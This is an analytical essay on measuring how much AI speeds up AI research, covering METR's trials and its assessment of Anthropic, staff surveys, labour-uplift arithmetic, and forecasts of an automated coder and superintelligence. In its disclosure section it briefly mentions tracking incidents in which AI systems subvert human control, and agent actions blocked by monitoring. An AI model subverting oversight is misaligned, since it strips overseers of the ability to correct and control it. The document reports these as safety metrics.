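The most rigorous way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. METR ran one in the first half of 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had shortened their work by 20%.

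The slowdown is out of date, because several generations of models have since replaced the tools the programmers used. But the difference between what they believed and what was measured still matters for every later survey. They believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was actually 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If people who report an uplift of 4 are overestimating by the same factor, their actual uplift is about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from other people using far better tools, but it shows how far sincere answers can be from the truth.

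Daniel Kokotajlo cites METR's follow-up trial as finding an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) explains that this is probably too low because the trial missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. More programmers than before refused to take part, even at $50 an hour, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Such randomised trials may become impossible as AI improves, because nobody will agree to work without it.

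In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have pursued anyway, to try to exclude work they would not otherwise have done. It expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

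In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing may have affected the replies. METR's own larger survey of technical workers, described the same month (METR, 2026), asked separately about speed, meaning how much faster people work, and value, meaning how much more they produce of what they, their team or their managers would find worthwhile. Someone who writes five tools in the time it used to take to write one has a speed uplift of five, but their value uplift may be barely above one if only one of the tools was needed.

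The highest figures come from the least formal source, Slack polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work. By October 2026, the reported uplift had reached 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. People who feel strongly about AI are more likely to respond, and they probably think of the tasks on which it helped them most.

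### Would a company give up 98% of its researchers?

In the November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the end of 2025.

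*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) converts both answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3. The published numbers fit a rule in which one researcher working s times as fast is worth s² researchers at normal speed. The speed is squared because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the staff raises output by only about 41%. If a team would accept losing 40% of its members in exchange for better AI, the remaining 60% must produce as much with that AI as the whole team did before. Each must therefore work 1 ÷ √0.6, or about 1.29, times as fast.

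The same rule can test other estimates. If the uplift in the first column below were correct, the last column shows the share of its researchers that a company should be willing to lose in order to keep its AI. Tadepalli calculated the figure for an uplift of 7, and the others are new calculations.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Researchers a company would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
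| 1.3 | Tadepalli's reading of OpenAI's survey | 41% |
| 1.55 | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic, spring 2026 | 58% |
| 4 | Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 94% |
| 7 | A value that Tadepalli used in an earlier calculation | 98% |
| 12 | Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 99.3% |

Tadepalli considers the results for high uplifts absurd, and suspects that Anthropic's own researchers would too. An uplift of 7 would also mean that the company would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than lose its AI. He suggests that people may report such numbers because they generalise from an unusually productive stretch of work, as he might have done after writing a review in eight hours that would once have taken a week. He also suggests that asking for a multiple may encourage large answers, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive would probably hesitate to report being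 1,100% more productive.

Greenblatt had reached a similar view of the March poll. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated that a true fourfold uplift would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. He would then expect an automated coder in about 1.3 years instead of four. He thought the real uplift was about 1.55 times for research as a whole and 1.75 times for the engineering part. He also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

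But the figure of 1.3 is not directly comparable with 4, 7 or 12, because Anthropic's March poll compared working with AI to working without it, while OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 1.5 over no AI, the total uplift would be 1.3 × 1.5, or about 1.95. The conversion also depends heavily on the assumption that doubling output takes four times as many researchers. If researchers duplicated so little of each other's work that twice as many did twice as much, giving up 40% of them would imply an uplift of 1.67 instead of 1.29, and the total would be 2.5.

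The question may also be hard to answer well, because researchers who imagine losing 40% of their team think of particular colleagues and what only they know, which a formula about interchangeable workers leaves out. And the median may understate the average gain, because use of agents is so uneven. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers used more than eleven times as much AI as the median researcher.

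Anthropic's code output provides a separate argument for a higher figure. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what an eightfold rise in merged code implies for research as a whole. Suppose researchers had spent half their time coding, and each project needed a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, they would still have to do the other half of the work, so they could complete at most twice as many projects and would need at most twice as much code. As a commenter on Kwa's note pointed out, this can't explain an eightfold rise unless some of the code is wasted.

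Researchers must therefore have found ways to use code in place of other work, perhaps by building tools or running more analyses. If coding and other work combine in the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa tried several standard models, and the uplift from coding agents alone was above 2 in all of them.

The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the new lines are padding, the useful increase is fourfold and the same formula gives 2. If much of the rest is long-deferred cleanup, the result is lower still. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

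This evidence fits an uplift of roughly 1.5x to 3x for research labour in 2026 better than 1.3x or 7x. The lower figure omits what older models already contributed, and the higher ones come from the kind of self-report that has been wrong before. Anthropic could also actually be ahead of OpenAI, which would widen the range. An easy way to find out would be to ask Anthropic's staff OpenAI's question, which compares working with AI to working without any.

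### From uplift to a date

Kokotajlo's simplified calculation of August 2026 put an automated coder about 21 months away, or in about May 2028. With an automated coder at a coding uplift of 20, the same calculation works for any starting value:

months = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (starting uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo chose his starting value of 2 by judgement, between the results of the METR trials and the Anthropic surveys. He also judged that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles every five months. In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend in model capability, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because colleagues he respects thought uplift was growing more slowly.

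The method can tolerate a steady bias in the surveys fairly well. If staff always exaggerate the excess threefold, it will still appear to double at the correct rate, but the starting value will be too high. For example, they will report an uplift of 4 when the true uplift is 2. The table shows how much this error in the starting value matters.

| Coding uplift at the start | Months to reach 20, doubling every 5 months | Months to reach 20, doubling every 3.5 months |
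| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 30 | 21 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |

Anyone who takes the October Slack polls literally should therefore expect an automated coder early in 2027. The polls asked about all of a person's work, and uplift on coding alone should be higher still, which would bring the date even closer. At an uplift of 1.3 the same formula points to early 2029. (For an automated coder the full AI Futures Model has a median of 32 instead of 20, which adds three or four months to each figure in the middle column.)

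Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend in Anthropic's index and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He also concluded that the work could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. But the published headline figures cover only two dates, so many different curves fit them. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a technology spreads, passes 95% as early as March 2027.

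The S-curve and the uplift extrapolation are the same assumption. If AI does a share p of the work instantly, the excess uplift equals p ÷ (1 − p), and when this doubles at regular intervals, p follows an S-curve. An uplift of 20 corresponds to a share of 95%. But the index implies that the excess doubled about every five weeks between February and August, four times as fast as Kokotajlo assumes. Both rates can't be right for the same quantity. Most likely, the index began so close to zero that its early growth rate is a poor guide to later growth, and supervision keeps uplift well below what the formula would give.

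Even an index value of 100% would not mean full automation, because at level 4 people still set the goals and check the results.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders could answer much of this question if companies published comparable data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics for AI's role in research, the pace of progress and human oversight. Nine track how far automation has gone. Two of these test what AI can do, through benchmarks of research tasks and randomised comparisons of people with and without AI. Three cover daily practice: staff surveys, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and how researchers spend their time. The other four are researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

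The oversight metrics include incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, and retrospective studies of how many errors reviewers missed. They matter here because a company that lets AI do more research without checking it may speed up more at first, then lose some of that gain when hidden mistakes come to light.

Chan and colleagues argue that the metrics work best in combination. A company could cut its research staff because AI had replaced them or because it was short of money, and headcount would fall in both cases. If compute spending and AI's share of researchers' tasks rose at the same time, replacement by AI would be much more likely.

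Companies have begun to publish some of these data voluntarily.

| Metric | Published by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Anthropic repeats a test of speeding up training code with every new model |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic's March poll and OpenAI's question about compute and headcount |
| How researchers spend their time | A section of OpenAI's November report |
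| Distribution of compute | Anthropic's division between safety and other research, for one week in July |
| Capital's share of spending | OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labour costs, in November |
| Subversion of oversight | Anthropic's related figure that monitoring blocked about 0.002% of agents' actions in August |

Each company chooses its own definitions and dates, so even these figures can't be compared. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Anthropic's March poll covered research teams, while its figures on code cover engineers. A company can also stop publishing a measure once the results become embarrassing.

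In September 2026 OpenAI called for AI companies, including itself, to be legally required to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself, and promised to keep reporting even without such a requirement. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for more sensitive metrics, such as the distribution of compute and capital's share of spending, and perhaps publish only industry totals. They think companies could start fairly easily with staff surveys and records of headcount, compute and spending, whereas randomised comparisons take much more effort.

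Confidentiality makes research on AI companies harder to check, as METR's study of Anthropic shows. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewed staffing data and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its internal data, so that they can verify published figures like the automation index.

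### What a high share means for the interval

If AI does almost all research work shortly before full automation, the feedback loop is nearly closed, but this doesn't directly imply a short interval to superintelligence.

If uplift is already high before full automation, part of the initial speed-up has already happened. In Forethought's model, an uplift of 4 doubles the pace of software progress, and an uplift of 20 raises it about 4.5-fold. To reach the model's median of eight times the 2020–2024 pace, progress would still have to quadruple at full automation if uplift were 4, but less than double if it were 20.

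A gradual acceleration doesn't necessarily change how long it takes to get from full automation to superhuman systems, because that depends on the pace after full automation. If returns to research effort (r) are 1, nine doublings of software at eight times today's pace take five months, whether the acceleration came all at once or over two years. But a gradual acceleration gives people more warning.

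A long period in which AI does a high share of the work could still shorten the interval in another way. If AI takes over everything except choosing research directions, and that last task takes years to automate, AI will keep improving at the other tasks in the meantime. The first system able to replace every researcher would then be far better than people at most of the work, and closer to superintelligence. If AI reaches human level on all tasks at about the same time, that first system would have further to go. The share of work AI does would look similar in both cases for a long time, so the index would have to show which tasks remain as well as how many.

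Companies may also find that researchers achieve little more even though AI does most of the work. The two main explanations are that the remaining human tasks limit progress or that chips do. Full automation could make progress jump in the first case but would change little in the second. Anthropic reports that code review, a human task, has already become a bottleneck, and that staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. OpenAI's question about giving up compute or headcount can help distinguish the two explanations. If researchers become willing to give up more and more colleagues but hardly any compute in exchange for better AI, chips are probably becoming the tighter limit.

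### How much weight these measures deserve

People can observe AI's share of research work well before full automation, and new figures now come out every few months. However, the share mainly shows how near full automation is, and has little effect on how long it then takes to reach superhuman systems. Labour uplift is somewhat more closely connected to that length of time, since it affects how much of the speed-up is still to come. Together with data on compute, it also helps estimate how fast research would run without human limits.

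Measurement error is moderate for the share of code, larger for the share of tasks and very large for uplift. The predicted arrival of an automated coder differs by almost two years between an uplift of 1.3 and one of 7, and credible people defended values close to each in the same month. A biased survey can still track change over time if companies keep asking the same people the same question. Anthropic lost that advantage when it switched from a formal poll to emoji reactions.

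A rising share of AI-led research is only slightly more useful than a rising share of AI-written code for settling the dispute between believers and sceptics, because those who hold the Amdahl picture can also expect the AI-led share to climb a long way before it stalls. The two sides disagree about whether uplift keeps growing as that share approaches 100%. On the Amdahl picture, uplift should level off as supervision and the choice of research directions take up more of people's time. That picture would be hard to defend if OpenAI's researchers were willing to give up 40% of their colleagues for better AI in 2026 and 80% in 2027.

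## Has AI progress already sped up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR estimated this after studying the company's internal data, and it guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The evidence for the doubling is stronger than the evidence for its cause. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments, AI labour may account for less than half of the acceleration.

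### The acceleration that came with reasoning models

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI did much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures of capability, using data up to April 2026. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the later results.

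Three of the four measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models scored higher from the start and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That may be because developers did not train their models for such conditions, but there was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

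A new training method can therefore double or triple the pace of progress without AI doing the research. Showing that AI has begun to speed up AI research requires evidence about the cause as well as the pace. Epoch AI found that several steadily accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the two lines, so it could not tell from its data whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

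### What METR measured

The METR study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

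The published evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. An index of this kind gives every model one ability score and every test a difficulty. The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index shows how they fit together:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The method can compare models that never took the same test. An old model fails the hardest questions and a new one gets all the easy ones right, but models in between have answered both kinds, and their results place easy and hard questions on the same scale.

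The scale has no natural unit, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point requires a software gain of about 17%. If that holds across the whole scale, 20 points require a 23-fold gain, and doubling the number of points gained per year means squaring the yearly growth in effective compute, for example from tenfold to a hundredfold. If points near the top of the scale are easier to gain, doubling the points gained per year means a smaller increase than that.

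| Estimate of Anthropic's pace since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

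Anthropic has made almost two years' worth of progress in one year, 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### How firm is the doubling?

Including Anthropic's unreleased models changes the result. An earlier estimate, in the document Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models, was about 1.7, and adding more recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, when Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, and no other change of pace. He thinks that explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included.

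A jump could also have been temporary. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more training compute than the trend predicted, since leaked information described a new tier of model, larger than Anthropic's previous best. If so, later models would fall back toward a slower pace. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which counts against this explanation. The Forecasting AI Futures post also raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for the tests it uses internally, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. Outsiders would find this harder to rule out.

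METR offered two explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is a measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores overstate their ability and the 1.4 deserves less weight. Both numbers may also be right, and Anthropic has sped up more than the industry has.

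Industry totals can mislead in the opposite direction, by speeding up when no single company has. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had kept growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. A chart of the best model from any company can likewise bend upwards when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

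The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's 19-month baseline period. If the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models doubled that month, following Epoch AI's pattern, the baseline average would be about 1.4 times the old pace, and continuing at the 2025 pace would look like a 1.4-fold acceleration. If the pace tripled, it would look like a 1.6-fold acceleration. This rough calculation ignores the one-off jump in scores that came with reasoning models, which would make the apparent acceleration smaller. METR saw data that might rule out this explanation, but outsiders can't check.

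These doubts don't make it likely that progress has stayed on its old trend, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1. But they do mean that the acceleration could plausibly be 1.4 or 1.5 rather than 2, a difference that matters a lot for forecasts.

### How close is Anthropic to its own threshold?

In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy has a threshold for such a speed-up, which it calls dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing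 research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Over the year, Anthropic's statements moved closer to saying that AI had doubled the speed of its research. With Mythos Preview, the company wrote that the overall gain was "well short of" twofold, as Kwa noted in July. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes greater uncertainty in the private version of that report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

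METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that their risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

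On pace alone, that's a reasonable reading of an estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, unless the fastest earlier rate was well above the average that METR used as its baseline. The condition about the cause is harder to judge because it excludes acceleration from compute, and critics of METR's 80% figure dispute how much of the acceleration comes from compute.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

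If AI is doubling overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than twofold, because their work is only one of several inputs. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

Cotra starts with effective compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, all of the extra growth has to come from software. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If it accounts for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

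To estimate the labour uplift behind this software progress, she assumes the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and experiment compute, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Software progress two to three times faster therefore requires a 4- to 9-fold labour uplift.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift that doubled the pace at the start is no longer enough to do so some months later. She puts the uplift needed by now at perhaps 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of 10 is like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

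The result is close to the 12-fold uplift reported in Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, a match Cotra finds surprisingly good. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the polls are poor evidence and her chain of reasoning gives an answer near 10 only if AI labour was the only thing that changed.

Others have estimated that a smaller uplift would double overall progress. Kwa guessed in July that it would take an uplift of around 3.5. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who defines labour uplift as Cotra does, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If software supplies two-thirds of overall progress, an assumption that reproduces Greenblatt's published results, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3, before allowing for easy ideas running out.

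### The missing experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its usual trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it almost certainly rose above that trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments.

If AI makes Anthropic's researchers K times as productive and the company adds no chips, then in Greenblatt's model, software progress becomes K^0.55 times as fast. But the researchers now have more ideas to test, so each chip is worth more. If chips cost the same as before, the company's best choice is to raise its experiment compute K-fold too. Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from chips.

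Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to extra experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but in Tadepalli's view it conspicuously did not rule out experiment compute.

The table shows how much the objection matters. It gives the labour uplift needed to produce each overall pace of progress, using Greenblatt's exponents and assuming software supplies two-thirds of progress. The calculations are new and leave out the effect of easy ideas running out.

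| Overall pace | Uplift needed if experiment compute is on trend | If experiment compute is twice its trend | If experiment compute rises in step with uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 times | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 times | 12 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

An uplift of 12 would therefore put Anthropic's progress at the top of METR's range if compute stayed on trend. An uplift of 2.4 would explain the main estimate if compute kept up, and other evidence on researchers' productivity suggests an uplift between 1.5 and 3. Tadepalli's objection therefore means that METR's finding no longer requires a speed-up that few researchers outside Anthropic's polls report.

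However, Anthropic seems unlikely to have raised its experiment compute all the way to 2.4 times its trend within a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the total grew fourfold in the past year, experiment compute would have had to grow more than ninefold, with its share of the total rising from, say, 30% to more than 70%. But the company needs much of its compute to serve customers, whose demand was growing very fast.

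AI labour also accounts for more of the gain if the price of extra chips rises steeply, because the company then buys fewer. In Greenblatt's model, labour would account for 80% of the gain instead of 55%, and chips for the rest, if each doubling of experiment compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive. That is a steep rise for a company that buys chips on the open market, but less so for one that has to divert them from paying customers.

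An intermediate adjustment attributes a little over half of the acceleration to AI labour. If experiment compute is at twice its trend, for instance, labour supplies about 63% of the combined gain, or half of the total when METR's unexplained 20% is included. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how its experiment compute has grown. It has proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, but a snapshot of one week can't show a trend.

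METR may already have allowed for all this. According to the assessment, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on reinforcement learning, pretraining and the training compute used in each area. Anthropic also provided interviews, in which METR could have asked about experiments. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to combine them. METR's 80% is a judgement, and the reasons for it are redacted.

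### What counts as AI's doing?

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "cause". In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic bought the extra experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI it would not have bought those chips, so in that sense AI caused the compute's contribution as well as its own. Someone asking how AI has affected the pace of progress so far could accept Tadepalli's argument and still credit AI with 80%.

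The split does matter for predicting what happens after full automation. A company whose labour doubles can double its experiments, but one whose labour grows a thousandfold cannot buy a thousand times as many chips. Suppose automation multiplied labour by 30. In Greenblatt's model, software progress would be 30 times as fast if the stock of chips also grew 30-fold, but 6.5 times as fast if it stayed fixed. Forecasters who credit labour alone with an acceleration that also came from more chips will expect far too large a jump.

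The table shows the AI-attributed acceleration, which is how fast progress would run if everything except AI labour had stayed on trend. It covers three estimates of the pace of progress, each under the two ways of dividing credit.

| Measured pace | AI causes 80% of the excess | AI causes 44% of the excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
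| 3 times | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of November 2026 used a multiplier of 1.7. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected before the assessment that AI would speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold during the year. If the lower pace is correct, Greenblatt was about right under either division of credit.

AI's share of the speedup has also changed over time. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies only to the present. In Cotra's reading of the assessment, progress may have sped up for a mix of reasons but has stayed fast mainly because of AI. This makes sense if the other causes were one-off improvements. A better training method raises scores once, and then the pace falls back unless further improvements follow.

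### Google DeepMind's return

Google DeepMind's recent results suggest that AI labour is not yet the main driver of progress. If it were, the companies with the best internal models should be increasing their lead, but Google DeepMind seems to have caught up. Tadepalli had not expected it to, partly because he thought better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that the company no longer belonged at the frontier. Six months earlier, its public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was much weaker than Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 Pro. Then it released Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, which did very well on benchmarks. Its published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic, so it doesn't seem to have caught up by automating its research further than they had.

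Tadepalli takes this as evidence that labour uplift isn't yet critical to progress at the frontier. It is fair evidence against one company soon being out of reach, but rather weak evidence about uplift. As he acknowledges, public models are a poor guide to the gap between companies' internal models. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows which approaches worked. Google designs its own AI chips and owns one of the world's largest stocks of computing power, so its return could equally support the view that experiment compute matters a great deal.

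### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks can mislead because developers can train for them. Pretraining loss, which companies usually keep secret, avoids much of this problem. A base model, before any further training, assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one-half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives three-quarters, the loss is 0.29. Perplexity expresses the same measure as e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

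In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR calculated from this data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

The usual scaling law makes this more striking. Loss falls toward a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable:

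loss = floor + k × (effective compute)^(−α)

Each doubling of effective compute removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so loss should fall more and more slowly if effective compute grows at a steady rate. For loss to fall seven times faster, effective compute in pretraining must have doubled more than seven times as often.

Taken as a lasting change of pace, that's hard to believe. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing only threefold a year, a sevenfold faster rate would be 3^7, or about 2,200-fold a year. A large step within a short period is more plausible. Several things could have produced one:

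- OpenAI may have returned to large pretraining runs after a time when it put more of its compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The record would then show a flat stretch followed by a steep drop.
- Better training data could lower the loss suddenly. More code in the training data would lower it on a test made of code, without an equal gain in other abilities.
- AI now writes much of the code at AI companies, and a related AI may find such code easier to predict. This matters only if the test text includes recent code.
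- Researchers may have found unusually good new training methods, with or without help from AI.

The first of these would be a matter of compute, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because that finding is about Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that most of AI's contribution is still to come. The record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved suddenly in 2026, but little evidence of whether AI was the reason.

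Anthropic responded with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had also proposed using loss to slow development, with each company promising not to cross agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing such limits on loss. For forecasting, it also matters that loss does not reflect any gains from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that was closely tied to the acceleration Epoch AI found, so a company could make its models much better at research while its loss curve stayed flat.

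### What an early acceleration means for the interval

If AI progress speeds up before AI research is fully automated, the interval starts sooner. The speedup affects the interval's length less directly, and part of that effect depends on whether the faster pace lasts.

In the growth equation, software can sustain a faster pace only if the growth rate of research effort rises by the same factor, whatever the value of r. An overall pace of 1.9 means software progress at about 2.35 times its old rate. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what sustaining that rate would take. If staff grow 2.3-fold a year and experiment compute 3.7-fold, labour uplift must rise about 13-fold every year under Greenblatt's exponents. The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, equivalent to 6.6-fold a year, though the two figures come from quite different surveys.

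So if uplift levelled off, a doubled pace of progress would drift back toward the old rate as easy ideas ran out. Cotra expects uplift to keep growing, because better models will automate more of the work, and warns that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation above supports neither outcome, but it shows how fast uplift must grow for the extrapolation to hold.

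Measurements over the coming year could show which is happening. In Greenblatt's model, with compute on trend, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 makes it almost 3 times as fast. So if Anthropic's polls were right, its progress should have been visibly faster in October than in March. METR's estimate of 1.9 covers the whole year, so it can't show this change, but quarterly scores on the index could. If the pace stays near 2 while AI takes over more of the work, that would suggest that chips, human tasks or a shortage of good ideas are limiting progress. There would be much stronger evidence that AI is speeding up its own development if the pace climbed from 2 to 3 and then 4 without faster growth in compute.

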